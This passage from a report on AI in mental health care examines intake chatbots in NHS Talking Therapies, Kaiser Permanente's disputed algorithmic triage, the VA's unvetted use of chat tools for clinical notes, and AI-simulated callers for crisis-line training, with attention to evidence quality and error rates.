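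Raters should not know how each note was produced, and some raters should be human. They would have to count more than false statements. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) offers a starting point because it separates invented facts from real ones that a summary has distorted. In one of its examples, a summary lists COVID as a diagnosis for a patient who had symptoms of it but turned out not to have it. For psychiatric notes, raters could also check for changes in the patient's own words, in the strength of statements about suicide, and in whether each finding is attributed to the clinician or the patient.

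The size of the test depends on the question. A few hundred notes should be enough to show a change in wording that affects most of them. Researchers would need roughly 3,300 visits in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 17% to 14.5% in the share of visits with a depression code, prescription or referral. They would need more if a few doctors accounted for many of the visits. A single practice couldn't collect that many visits, but a large health system probably could within a year.

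## Intake and triage at NHS Talking Therapies and Kaiser Permanente

Unlike software that drafts therapy notes, intake software is used before the clinician has met the patient. It can influence which patients a clinician meets, how soon, and what the clinician expects to find. England's public talking therapy service and Kaiser Permanente, a large American health insurer that also runs its own hospitals and clinics, both let people with anxiety or depression start online. Public documents don't establish that either system uses a language model, and the evidence suggests that Kaiser uses something much simpler.

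### How people refer themselves in England

NHS Talking Therapies treats common conditions such as depression, panic disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder. It received over 1.76 million referrals in 2022–23, according to *Supporting documents for consultation* (2025) from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use. A family doctor can refer a patient, but people can also refer themselves by phone, web form or, in many areas, a chatbot on the service's website.

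NICE reports that about 40% of NHS Talking Therapies services use a chatbot called Limbic Access. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, 2023) describes how it works. Rollwage works for Limbic, the company that makes the chatbot. The chatbot first checks the person's age and location, and directs anyone the service doesn't cover to other help. It then collects contact details and other information required for a referral. The person can then submit the referral or go on to clinical questions, and about 97% go on. They describe their problem in their own words and fill in the PHQ-9 for depression, the GAD-7 for anxiety, and a scale of how much their problems interfere with work and daily life.

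Limbic Access puts the patient's answers in their record, along with a report that summarises their concerns, level of risk and possible diagnoses. A clinician reads this before the assessment, the appointment where clinician and patient identify the main problem and discuss treatment.

Wysa's Digital Referral Assistant, which several services use, collects personal details first. Staff then accept or reject the referral before the chatbot moves on to the questionnaires. The chatbot also offers mindfulness exercises during the process, flags people who meet the service's own criteria for concern, and sends the clinician a summary. Services pay £1.39 to £3.90 per referral for Wysa's tool, plus a £10,180 setup fee, and £4.20 to £6.59 per referral for Limbic's.

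Most of this needs no language model. The eligibility check is a simple rule. The PHQ-9 and GAD-7 have fixed questions, and the score is the sum of the answers, each worth 0 to 3 points. Limbic Access needs something more to suggest diagnoses, and either tool might use a language model to hold the conversation or write the summary. NICE calls Limbic Access an AI chatbot and Wysa's tool "AI-supported", but doesn't specify which kind of model either uses. Rollwage's data end in August 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If Limbic has since added a newer language model, those results are for an older version of the product.

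### More referrals, but from whom?

The best-known study of Limbic Access, *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment* (Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024), compared referrals at 14 services that introduced the chatbot with those at 14 similar services that kept using web forms and other methods. The data covered about 129,400 patients. In the three months after the launch, referrals rose by 15% at the services with the chatbot and by 6% at the others.

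The researchers analysed 42,332 written comments from people who had used the chatbot, a figure that some summaries of the study wrongly give as the number of patients. A text classifier labelled 89% of the comments positive and 4% negative. But people could comment only after completing a referral, so these figures leave out anyone who disliked the chatbot so much that they quit before finishing.

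Referrals rose more among minority groups. Loh Down on Science's *Bot Therapy* gives increases of 179% for non-binary people and 29% for ethnic minorities. An earlier version of the paper gave 235% and 31%. In their comments, bisexual people and people from gender minorities were more likely than others to mention not having to talk to a human. Asian and Black people more often wrote that the process had made them realise they needed help.

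Some of these gains may come from better record-keeping. In the earlier version, referrals rose by 18% among women, 16% among men and 235% among non-binary people, but by only 15% overall. This is possible if referrals with no recorded gender grew more slowly or fell, and a chatbot that asks everyone about their gender could easily reduce the number of such records. The mismatch could also have arisen because the researchers took the totals from annual reports and the group figures from quarterly ones. A large percentage rise is also easier to reach in a small group.

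The study's main strength is its comparison with other services, because a national campaign or a seasonal peak should affect both groups. The different launch dates also help. However, services chose whether to adopt the chatbot, and managers keen on new technology may also have been trying to attract patients in other ways, though the researchers knew of no wider digital programme at any of the services. The significance test also counted each patient separately, although whole services adopted the chatbot. With only 14 services in each group, the 9-point difference is less certain than the large number of patients makes it appear.

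More referrals don't necessarily mean more treatment. The earlier version counted extra referrals when it estimated that about 14,000 additional people had entered treatment, 9% of the roughly 157,000 who had used the chatbot by then. Rollwage notes that 31% of people referred in 2021–22 left the waiting list before treatment began. However, the study found that the share of people who got an assessment did not fall after the launch. In *City academic authors Nature Medicine article*, Wigmore reports that Jacqueline Sin, a professor of mental health nursing, argued in a commentary that researchers still need to check whether better access leads to good treatment and outcomes.

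### Where the 12.7 minutes come from

Limbic's main efficiency claim is that its chatbot saves clinicians 12.7 minutes per assessment. The figure comes from Rollwage's study of 64,862 patients at nine services run by one provider, Everyturn Mental Health. Assessments averaged 41.6 minutes for the roughly one-third of patients who had referred themselves through the chatbot, compared with 54.4 minutes for everyone else.

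The chatbot group also did better on almost every other measure. They waited 15.2 days for an assessment, compared with 17.4 for the other patients, and fewer of them dropped out (21.9% against 26.7%). Among patients who finished treatment, 58% of the chatbot group recovered, compared with 27.4% of the others.

That last result is a reason to be careful with the rest. It's hard to see how answering some questions before the first appointment could double the recovery rate. It seems more likely that the people who chose the chatbot were already different, perhaps more motivated or better organised. Rollwage adjusted for severity, but measured it by the level of treatment clinicians assigned, and clinicians may have based that partly on the chatbot's report. Rollwage also had no demographic data on the comparison group. He acknowledges that other differences could remain, but thinks they are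 unlikely to explain the results, because another study found better recovery across whole providers that had adopted the tool.

Everyturn used the questionnaire scores to decide how long an appointment each patient needed, and mild cases could get shorter ones. Some of the 12.7 minutes saved may therefore reflect shorter bookings rather than clinicians completing the same assessment faster. Patients who used the chatbot but skipped the clinical questions had assessments of 52.8 minutes, compared with 40.6 minutes for those who answered them. Rollwage takes this as evidence that the information itself saves time, but the same difference would also appear if the service could not book short appointments for patients without scores.

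NICE concluded that the net saving was uncertain, and it also wants to know how the tools affect administrative work. Its clinical experts expected services to use any time saved for better conversations, not to cut the time a patient spends with a clinician. But the 12.7 minutes saved came from shorter assessments, which means patients spent less time with a clinician.

### NICE's conditional approval

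In July 2025, NICE said services could use both tools for three years while the companies collect better evidence. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for digital front door technologies* (2025) sets out what they need to collect. The companies must confirm to NICE every year that the work is on track, and NICE can withdraw its guidance if it isn't.

The evidence behind the decision was limited. The committee had ten sources on Limbic Access, including two large peer-reviewed studies. It had three on Wysa's tool, all of them responses to requests from NICE. Most of the information came from the companies or from papers whose authors mostly had ties to them. The committee didn't think this invalidated the findings, but it wanted independent research. It judged the tools low risk because they are optional and a clinician still assesses the patient.

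NICE's reviewers found no published economic studies that met their criteria. They worked out instead how much good the tools would have to do to be worth the money. NICE measures health in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, where one QALY is a year in full health, and for this calculation it valued one at £20,000. If the tools saved no time at all, each referral would need to produce 0.0003 QALYs to cover the licence fee:

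0.0003 × £20,000 = £6

That target is less than three hours of full health per person, a gain small enough to be easily cancelled out. If the software caused one person in a thousand to miss out on care, and each lost the equivalent of three and a half months of full health, the average loss would be about 0.0003 QALYs per referral. NICE's figure also covers only the licence, and its experts warned that the cost of safety checks can be significant.

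### Who gets to name the problem

The NHS Talking Therapies manual requires a full assessment by a clinician before anyone assigns a "problem descriptor", the label for a patient's main problem, such as generalised anxiety disorder. This label guides the choice of treatment. Limbic Access can suggest problem descriptors before the assessment. NICE left this function out of its evaluation, so its conditional approval doesn't cover the part of the software that comes closest to diagnosis.

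Clinical and patient experts told NICE that some of these tools might present information selectively and so lead clinicians towards a wrong diagnosis. For example, a man might refer himself because he worries constantly and sleeps badly. He scores high on the GAD-7, and the summary mentions worry, poor sleep and probable generalised anxiety. He also typed that the trouble started after a car crash, but the summary omits this. The clinician asks about worry and never learns that he has nightmares. The man may then start treatment for generalised anxiety when he needs treatment for trauma. Nothing in the summary is false, so the clinician has little reason to check what he typed.

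In Rollwage's study, 5.8% of the chatbot group who finished treatment had moved to a more or less intensive level of treatment along the way, compared with 10.5% of the others. Rollwage counts fewer changes as a sign of more accurate assessment, but automation bias could also lower the number if clinicians held on to a first impression that the software had given them.

NICE's experts proposed a better test, comparing the problem descriptors from ordinary assessments with those from a thorough "gold standard" assessment. Researchers could do this for patients who came through a chatbot and for those who came by other routes. If the chatbot group's descriptors were wrong more often, and wrong in the direction of the software's suggestions, that would be strong evidence that the software was steering the assessments.

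Some services have gone further than the manual allows. NICE's consultation documents note that digital tools in some areas let people start digital therapy before a clinician has assessed them.

### Kaiser's phone operators and online questionnaire

Kaiser and its therapists in Northern California are in a dispute over whether software and clerical staff have taken over triage. Most of the details come from the therapists' union, the National Union of Healthcare Workers, which has also been negotiating a new contract with Kaiser.

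According to a complaint that NUHW (2026) sent to state and federal regulators, people who called about a mental health problem before 2024 spoke to a licensed therapist with special training in triage, usually for 10 to 15 minutes. The therapist asked about the caller's history and about self-harm, made a preliminary diagnosis, and decided whether the caller needed the emergency room, an urgent appointment within 48 hours or an ordinary one within ten working days. The therapist could also hear whether the caller sounded flat, frantic or drunk.

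The union says that clerical staff now take these calls and read out scripted questions, and that an algorithm uses the answers to determine what happens next, usually in under three minutes. NUHW's *Complaint seeks to stop Kaiser Permanente from using telephone operators to triage* (2025) made this allegation about Northern California. Courthouse News' *Kaiser accused of illegally using clerical staff, algorithms to triage suicidal patients* (2025) covered an earlier complaint about Southern California. KQED's *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health* reports that Kaiser says it trains clerical staff to pass emergencies on to clinicians.

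The 2026 complaint is about the second route, an "e-visit" on Kaiser's website. Its opening page says that it is for non-urgent problems and tells people who are thinking of harming themselves to call their local clinic. Patients then answer up to 15 multiple-choice questions, seven from the GAD-7 and eight of the nine from the PHQ-9. The omitted question is the last, which asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself. Limbic Access includes this question, and Rollwage describes it as necessary for judging a patient's risk.

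The union reports four test runs, between April and June 2026, with different levels of symptoms. Each time, a recommendation appeared within seconds.

| Depression score (out of 24) | Anxiety score (out of 21) | What the e-visit recommended |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Stress support, self-care apps or classes, or contacting a local clinic |
| 7 | 7 | Virtual therapy with Meru Health |
| 14 | 13 | Virtual therapy with Meru Health |
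| 24 | 21 | Virtual therapy with Two Chairs, or therapy with Kaiser |

The person in the last row had the highest possible scores, having answered "nearly every day" to every question, including those about hopelessness and feeling like a failure. The e-visit offered a choice of therapy appointments but didn't show how soon they would be, and according to the union it didn't suggest urgent care.

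In the first row, the questionnaire ended after its first page, which has four questions about low mood, loss of interest, nervousness and worry. Someone who reports none of these but can't sleep, barely eats and has no energy would presumably never be asked about those symptoms.

### What is known about Kaiser's software

Newser's *Mental Health Staffs Walk Out Over AI Policies* reports that the union describes an online questionnaire as "powered by AI". The union's own evidence suggests ordinary software that adds up points and looks up the result in a table. Four runs of the questionnaire can't prove this, but its multiple-choice answers leave a language model little to interpret. Kaiser says the e-visit "does not use AI to diagnose patients, make clinical decisions, or determine medical necessity", according to CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental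 health patients* (2026). Kaiser gave CalMatters no further details. It had earlier told The Markup, for *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care worse* (2026), that it doesn't share specific information about its internal systems, for security and operational reasons.

Even if Kaiser's denial is accurate, it may not settle whether Kaiser complied with the California law that the union cites. That law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" that a health plan uses to decide whether care is medically necessary, which could include a points table as well as a language model. It bars such a tool from replacing a clinician's decision and from denying, delaying or changing care on the basis of medical necessity.

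The legal dispute is more likely to depend on whether the e-visit makes decisions of this kind. Kaiser describes it as "an additional path to getting care" and points out that every screen shows a phone number for a live person. The union argues that members can't get covered therapy without a referral from Kaiser, so a tool that refers some people and gives others self-care apps is deciding who gets care. California's Department of Managed Health Care, which regulates health plans, is investigating.

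Kaiser and the union also disagree about whether a clinician reviews the answers. A Kaiser blog post about e-visits in general says that a health professional reviews them and the member gets a reply within four hours. The union responds that nobody could review answers in the few seconds before the recommendation appears. Both could be right if a clinician reviews them later. It would then matter how often the clinician changes the recommendation, and whether the patient has already booked something else before the review.

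Triage software can keep people from treatment even without AI. In February 2026, Kaiser agreed to pay more than $28 million to patients who had gone outside its network for mental health care between 2021 and 2024. In its announcement, the US Department of Labor said Kaiser had used patients' questionnaire answers to improperly prevent them from receiving care, according to *Mental health workers say algorithmic triage is hurting patients* (Romeo, 2026). Kaiser told Romeo that the matter did not involve AI.

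### Clinicians' reports, the strike and the hearing

Several Kaiser clinicians have described harm to patients. Harimandir Khalsa, a triage clinician in Walnut Creek, told Romeo that her team had shrunk from nine people to three in about three years. She said she had seen weeks-long delays and cases where the new system missed self-harm or an earlier suicide attempt. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a therapist in Oakland, told CalMatters that the patients she sees about two weeks after triage are much more seriously ill than they used to be.

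These clinicians see what happens to patients after triage, so their accounts deserve attention, but the accounts don't establish how common the problem is or whether the old system missed fewer cases. Therapists meet the people whom triage got wrong but have no reason to meet those it correctly sent elsewhere. Marcucci-Morris also sits on the union's bargaining committee, and the union helps fund Capital & Main, which published Romeo's article.

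Up to 2,400 therapists, psychologists and social workers held a one-day strike on 18 March 2026, partly over these issues. They wanted the contract to state that AI would assist but not replace them, and the union says Kaiser refused. In July, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors held a hearing, which Kaiser did not attend. The city can't regulate Kaiser's triage, but it is a large customer. KQED reports that the city, the school district and other public employers together paid Kaiser $508 million in premiums last year. Gokhale (2026) reported on 3 September, in *San Francisco supervisors call on Kaiser to limit use of AI*, that the board had since adopted a resolution urging Kaiser to limit AI in mental health care.

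As of late August 2026, the therapists had been without a contract since September 2025. Two other labor agreements at Kaiser do not cover them. Pleasanton Weekly's *Kaiser Permanente health care workers ratify new contract* (2026) is about a different union with roughly 31,000 members, and MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* describes a deal with the Alliance of Health Care Unions that gives workers a say in decisions about AI.

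Limbic also sells its software in the United States, where workers at one provider, Wisconsin-based Rogers Behavioral Health, make similar complaints. Rogers uses Limbic's intake chatbot and an AI voice agent. Erin Quinlan, a behavioural specialist there, told Romeo that a patient at very severe risk of suicide needed inpatient care but ended up in the least intensive programme in her building. Rogers replied that only licensed clinicians decide on admission and placement. If so, a clinician approved that placement, and finding out whether the software influenced the decision would require the intake report the clinician read. NICE's experts would need the same evidence to settle their worry about selective summaries.

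### Missed emergencies and false alarms

Under-triage and over-triage rates would be more informative about any of these tools than minutes saved. The under-triage rate is the share of urgent cases that the tool treats as routine, and the over-triage rate is the share of routine cases that it treats as urgent. Rollwage reported neither rate for Limbic Access, and four test runs can't provide them for Kaiser.

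Lowering the under-triage rate tends to raise the over-triage rate, and vice versa. Suppose 10,000 people complete an online intake and 200 of them need help within two days. A tool with 10% under-triage and 10% over-triage would miss 20 of the 200 and wrongly flag 980 of the other 9,800. Staff would have 1,160 urgent flags to deal with, fewer than one in six of them correct. A manager with too few clinicians would be tempted to make the tool less sensitive. That would reduce false alarms immediately, but the extra missed cases might not come to light for months.

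A language model could in principle do better than a fixed questionnaire, because it can respond to things the questionnaire's options don't cover. If a woman types that she has been sorting out who will take her dog, it could ask why. Evidence that models do this reliably with real patients is limited, since most of the studies that Leung and colleagues reviewed used invented cases or simulations. Real patients often leave out important symptoms that an invented case would usually state, and Marcucci-Morris notes that people with depression commonly play theirs down.

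Average error rates can hide differences between groups. Rush, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, writes that digital triage can make decisions more consistent but can also inherit bias or make it worse. NICE heard that chatbots might misinterpret people whose first language isn't English. A service would therefore need to calculate both rates separately for these patients, but a single clinic may have too few of them for reliable estimates.

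### Overriding the tool and counting the people turned away

In England, the clinician who does the assessment has a whole appointment in which she can ignore the chatbot's report, ask everything again and choose a different problem descriptor. This protects patients reasonably well as long as the service follows the manual and she hasn't already made up her mind from the report.

At Kaiser, the patient is best placed to override the e-visit, by calling the number on the screen, but that is a lot to ask of someone with severe depression. Marcucci-Morris told Romeo that lack of motivation and follow-through are among its most common symptoms, yet patients now have to coordinate their own care. A clinician can correct the recommendation at the first appointment, perhaps two weeks later, but a patient who accepts the offer of a self-care app may never have one.

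In both systems, it is hard to find out what happens to people who don't complete intake. English services publish figures on referrals, waiting times and recovery, but these leave out anyone who gives up on the chatbot before submitting a referral. NICE's committee noted the lack of evidence on people who can't access the service or are referred elsewhere. Its list of evidence gaps for the companies to fill includes how many people complete a referral, but not what happens to those who don't.

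Kaiser must send the state quarterly progress reports under a plan to correct earlier failings in its mental health care. It also has the answers of everyone who completes an e-visit, so it could have licensed clinicians phone a random sample of the patients it directed to apps and classes. If they called 500 of 10,000 such patients and found five who needed urgent care, Kaiser could estimate that about 100 of the 10,000 needed it.

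## General chat tools for paperwork at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

Kaiser's dispute with its therapists is partly about whether software makes clinical decisions or just points people towards care. A similar question arose in 2026 at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the country's largest health system. VA clinicians were using two general chat assistants to write and summarise clinical notes, and the department had not applied the safeguards it requires for clinical AI.

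The evidence comes from two reports by VA's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), the department's watchdog. It issued an early warning in January, VA OIG's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and a full report in June, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). Both cover all VA health care, and neither has findings specific to mental health. The inspectors interviewed leaders and read policies, internal messages and minutes. They did not compare AI-written notes with what patients had said, and they describe no cases of a chat tool harming a patient. The reports are therefore good evidence that checks were missing, but they can't show how often the tools go wrong.

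### From prompt to medical record

Staff may use two general chat tools with patient information: VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician pastes in clinical material, such as a transcript or old notes, and tells the model what to write. The clinician can then copy the output into the patient's health record or use it when deciding on treatment.

Nobody knows how many VA clinicians use general chat tools for paperwork. MeriTalk reports that VA GPT had more than 95,000 users and that VA described it as a help with administrative tasks. But VA OIG looked through the 135 prompts in a prompt-sharing app built by two employees and found that 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing notes, 17 for summarising and six for something else. People who share prompts are probably keener than most, so the mix may not be typical.

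The prompts matter because they take the place of the design and testing that a scribe's maker would do. Suppose a psychologist shares a prompt asking for "a concise progress note covering symptoms, interventions and plan". A patient mentions that his wife has locked up his guns. The remark doesn't fit easily under any of the three headings, so the model may leave it out, and it may omit similar remarks for every colleague who uses the prompt. VA offered tips on writing prompts but did not vet the ones that staff shared.

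For error rates, the inspectors relied on the vendor-linked study in which 50 doctors checked AI-written notes sentence by sentence. They add that 44% of the inventions and 17% of the omissions it found were major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The rates are percentages of sentences, although Task & Purpose, which identifies the vendor as TORTUS AI, describes them as errors in 1% to 3% of "cases". If each sentence in a 30-sentence note had the study's 1.5% chance of being invented, independently of the others, 36% of notes would contain at least one invention. Errors probably cluster in bad notes, which would lower that share. The study didn't test VA's tools or its employees' prompts.

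### No mention of AI in the safety reports

VA staff report medical errors and near misses through a system shared with the Defense Department. It receives about 180,000 reports a year. The VA Office of Inspector General searched the system for any mention of AI and found none.

With so many people using the tools, this probably reflects the reporting more than the tools. The form had no category for AI. In 2025, VA's National Center for Patient Safety asked the Defense Health Agency to add one, but no formal decision followed. A safety manager usually classifies an event by what happened to the patient. If a psychiatrist restarts a drug because an AI summary left out that it once made the patient suicidal, the manager would probably record a "medication error".

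A new category would help only if the person filling in the form knew that AI had written the summary. VA had no way of identifying AI-written text in its records, so a colleague reading the summary a year later would have no reason to suspect that AI wrote it. VA would need to label the text when a clinician pastes it in, or keep the chat logs and match them against the record after an incident. Logs would not depend on a busy clinician to tick a box, though heavy editing would make a match harder to find.

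The people who introduced the tools had also not coordinated with the patient safety centre. According to VA OIG, the department's Chief AI Officer and the acting director of the National AI Institute, which had three staff, led the work on AI in health care through an informal collaboration. The patient safety centre's AI lead recalled a single meeting with the office above the institute and said attempts to arrange more regular contact had failed.

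### Why the scribe got checks and the chat tools didn't

Meanwhile, VA was piloting an ambient scribe, which it classed as "high-impact". *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), requires minimum safeguards for AI with that label. The label applies when an AI's output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

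| | Ambient scribe | VA GPT and Copilot Chat |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact label | Yes | No |
| Who writes the instructions | Mainly the vendor | Each user |
| Testing before clinical use | Required | Not required |
| Monitoring | Clinicians' feedback and audits of sample notes | No formal process for tracking risks |

The details of how the scribe is monitored come from a manager at its maker, Abridge, in a sponsored Becker's Hospital Review article, *How the country’s largest health system is scaling ambient AI at speed* (2026). He said Abridge always ranked first for quality in the audits but gave no other results.

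VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and said that users were responsible for how they used them. VA's Office of Inspector General rejected the comparison, because a search engine finds pages that someone else wrote, while a chat tool writes new text. A psychiatrist who searches for lithium's side effects can see who published the answer. If she asks a chat tool to summarize a patient's last ten visits, she has to reread the ten notes to check the summary.

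After the January warning, a VA official gave a different defence in Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*, saying that clinicians use AI only as "a support tool" and staff make all the decisions. But OMB says that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. VA had also labelled the scribe high-impact, even though a clinician reviews its drafts too.

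A stronger argument for VA is that most uses of a general chat tool are harmless, and testing every one would waste effort. VA OIG inspectors used Copilot Chat to review their interview transcripts, and argued that this was not high-impact because the output was not the main basis for any decision. But they still used standardised prompts that colleagues had reviewed, and checked the results against the original transcripts. By the same reasoning, VA could skip testing for emails and treat "writing clinical notes with VA GPT" as a separate use with its own tests.

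Somebody has to notice that separate use, which is harder with a chat tool than with a scribe. A scribe has one purpose, so whoever proposes buying it has to say that it will write medical notes. An agency can adopt a chat tool for paperwork, and clinicians can then find clinical uses for it without filing a proposal. Federal reporting rules make such uses easy to overlook. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report common uses collectively, including "generating first drafts of documents" and summarising long reports. High-impact uses still need their own entry, but drafting a psychiatric assessment also fits the description of a common use.

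VA's leaders also had reasons to hurry. In an April 2025 email that the ACLU (2025) published, VA technology leader Charles Worthington summarised the new budget office memo as an instruction to continue the department's work "but go faster", though he noted that many of the old requirements remained. Another leader told the inspectors that the guidance was to push risk management down to "the lowest reasonable level", which for a shared prompt can mean leaving it to one therapist at the end of a clinic.

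### More governance, but little evidence on psychiatric notes

The scribe's safeguards don't establish that it writes good mental health notes. When VA researchers compared eleven scribes with human note-takers, the scribes did worse on every measure. Federal Practitioner reports that the five simulated cases were back pain, chest pain, newly diagnosed diabetes, a pharmacy consultation and a heart failure follow-up. None was psychiatric. In the back pain case, the scribes averaged 20.3 points out of 50 and the humans 43.8. The researchers' contracts prevented them from reporting how individual products did.

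Some mental health clinicians may not have had access to the scribe. Montana VA announced it for primary care, as did VA Southern Nevada Healthcare System's *Transforming care through conversation VA's Ambient AI Scribe initiative* (2026). A psychologist at either site who wanted a machine-written draft could have used VA GPT, which was open to all employees and had fewer checks. Veterans in Montana can decline the scribe, but they have little chance to object if a psychologist pastes notes into a chat tool after the appointment.

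VA has since expanded the scribe. MeriTalk reported in September 2026 that more than 11,000 providers could use it. Robles (2026) wrote in *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots* that the department was seeking a contract to extend it further.

### VA's reply

VA OIG made three recommendations to the head of VA's health service:

1. Review how staff use the chat tools, define which clinical uses are allowed, and decide who oversees them.
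2. Evaluate whether the safeguards for high-impact tools such as the scribe should also apply to the chat tools in clinical work.
3. Build AI into existing patient safety programmes and train staff to recognise and report AI-related events.

The department agreed with the second and third, and "in principle" with the first. It promised guidance covering tests before clinical use, continued monitoring and penalties for misuse, and set April 2027 as the target for all three. The patient safety centre already has a seat on a committee that assesses AI and has supplied material for the launch of new tools. It also plans to add an AI category to the reporting system.

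VA may introduce new tools before the rules for them are in place. In September, acting Chief AI Officer Kimberly McManus announced more general-use AI and more training for VA staff, according to MeriTalk. John Bartrum, who signed VA's reply, resigned in July. FedScoop reports that his acting successor named the scribe among his priorities.

VA has been much quicker to measure the benefits. In its AI strategy, VA (2025) estimated that VA GPT saved each pilot user about ten hours a month at a cost of $1.25. McManus later cited a study in which employees using general-purpose tools saved about six hours a week. These savings may be real, and they would be valuable in a system short of staff. But the figures don't distinguish time saved by not retyping a patient's history from time saved by leaving it out.

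### Letters, treatment plans and requests for payment

Demand for these tools goes well beyond session notes. In 2024, Healthcare IT News' *AI's value is not yet clear in benefits administration, says VA* reported that many VA offices were asking for generative AI to draft correspondence and summarise information. Outside VA, therapists in the 30-country survey already used such tools for treatment planning about as often as for administration. A treatment plan is partly paperwork, because insurers and clinics require one, but it also states what the therapist will do.

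In prior authorisation, a clinic writes a request for treatment and the insurer decides whether to pay before treatment starts. Existing rules focus on the insurer's review. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for allocating care under public insurance or controlling health insurance costs, but this binds only federal agencies. The California law at issue in the Kaiser dispute restricts software that health plans use to judge whether care is necessary. Neither rule covers a private therapist who asks ChatGPT to make her request more persuasive. If ChatGPT changes weekly panic attacks to "frequent, debilitating" ones, the insurer may approve the sessions, but the patient will have a more severe illness on file than the one she described.

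### When a disability report becomes clinical

Suppose a VA psychologist has spent a year treating a veteran for post-traumatic stress disorder and has to write a report for his disability claim. She has written in her notes that he works three mornings a week at his brother's garage, that his brother sends him home when customers start shouting, and that he slept better in the week before his last appointment.

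She first asks VA GPT to put his name, the treatment dates and the clinic's address into a standard form. A mistake in this clerical work could delay the claim, but anyone with the file could correct it.

She then pastes in the year's notes and asks for a one-page summary. The draft includes the statements that he "is employed part-time" and "reports improved sleep". Both are true, but an assessor could reasonably conclude from them that he can hold down an ordinary job. He has this one only because his brother makes allowances for him. Writing the report became clinical work when the model started selecting which facts would represent his condition to someone deciding on his benefits. If the draft adds that his symptoms cause "mild occupational impairment", the model has also added a judgement that is not in her notes.

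A referral letter also mixes administrative and clinical content. The model can fill in an appointment date without affecting care, but if it shortens "possible bipolar disorder, please assess" to "bipolar disorder", the next psychiatrist may start from a diagnosis that nobody has made. A practical test for either document, whatever its title or the software used, is whether different facts or wording could change what the reader does for the patient.

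OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for deciding on government benefits. VA could reply that the psychologist signs the report and a human assessor decides the claim. That reply is fair if the psychologist has checked the summary against her notes and the assessor considers other evidence. If neither does, the assessor is in practice deciding the claim on the facts the model selected.

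Faster processing could make a second look less likely. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *VA Expands AI Footprint With 367 Use Cases Across Enterprise*, VA wants to use AI to process initial claims from people leaving active duty in five days or fewer, down from more than 45. Veterans would benefit from quicker payments, but an assessor would have less time to ask what the job at the garage involves.

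The psychologist could write the paragraph on his work and daily life herself and use VA GPT only for the form and the treatment dates. She could also show him the report before she sends it, because he would notice that it left out his brother, even though he hasn't read a year's worth of notes.

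## Simulated patients for training counsellors and crisis line staff

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) also uses AI to simulate patients for training new staff at its Veterans Crisis Line, which answers calls, texts and chats. With a language model playing the caller, a trainee can ask about suicide clumsily, see what happens and try again without hurting anyone. VA's innovation office, VHA Innovation Ecosystem, calls the programme "low-risk, high-reward". The direct risk to veterans is low because they never see the model's output, but trainees can carry any bad habits they learn from the software into conversations with veterans.

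### Crisis lines that use simulations

The simulations come from ReflexAI, whose founders, Sam Dorison and John Callery, began this work at the Trevor Project, a crisis service for LGBTQ young people. Hepburn reports in *Flight Simulators for Mental Health* that Google gave the Trevor Project $2.7 million and lent it nearly 30 employees for six months to build two simulated young people, Drew and Riley. Dorison told her that trainees who had practised with the simulations were more comfortable asking about suicide directly. He and Callery founded ReflexAI in 2022, when other crisis organisations began asking for the technology.

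ReflexAI started work with the Veterans Crisis Line in September 2023. According to Mission Daybreak's *ReflexAI*, a page from the VA competition in which the company won second place, a full cohort of new trainees first used the tools in May 2024, and VA planned to extend them to more than 1,200 existing responders. In September, VA (2024) announced that the simulations were part of new employees' training. Trainees exchange messages with eight characters that ReflexAI refined with crisis line staff. The company also gathered views from more than 500 veterans. Nextgov's *VA's latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026) reports that the crisis line still had AI-based training this year.

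Lines for Life answers calls in Oregon to 988, the US suicide and crisis number. It adopted ReflexAI's tools in January 2024. One of the simulated callers is Finley, from eastern Oregon, who may be having suicidal thoughts after a disappointment at work. Trainees take a lesson as a group, practise separately with the software, and then meet again for a discussion.

Staff seem to like the tools. In pilots, leaders and trainers at the Veterans Crisis Line rated them highly for realism and for their effect on skills. But these ratings were opinions, and a trainer can find a simulated caller convincing without knowing what trainees learn from it.

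### Ninety-four novices and three simulated patients

The best evidence on what trainees learn comes from *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford experiment with 94 people in the United States and Britain. Participants had some interest in counselling but less than a year's experience, and each took part in a 75-minute online session.

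After a short tutorial, participants chatted by text for ten minutes with a simulated man who was lonely over the holidays. They then practised for 20 minutes with a veteran who wanted to see his children again, and finally spent ten minutes with a young person with low mood and poor self-esteem. OpenAI's GPT-4o played all three. Participants were randomly assigned to practise with or without feedback. In the feedback group, a second model commented on each message the trainee sent to the veteran, explained what could be better and offered an alternative.

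Other software labelled the trainees' messages in the first and last chats for strong empathy, good questions, poor suggestions and good reflections, in which the counsellor restates what the patient has said or implied. The table shows how each type's share of messages changed, in percentage points, with the effect size *d* in brackets.

| | Practice alone | Practice with feedback | Difference between groups |
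|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 (−0.52) | +5.4 (0.23) | 15 (0.72) |
| Good reflections | +1.4 (0.18) | +3.7 (0.32) | 2.3 (0.20) |
| Good questions | +2.4 (0.12) | +6.6 (0.36) | 4.1 (0.22) |
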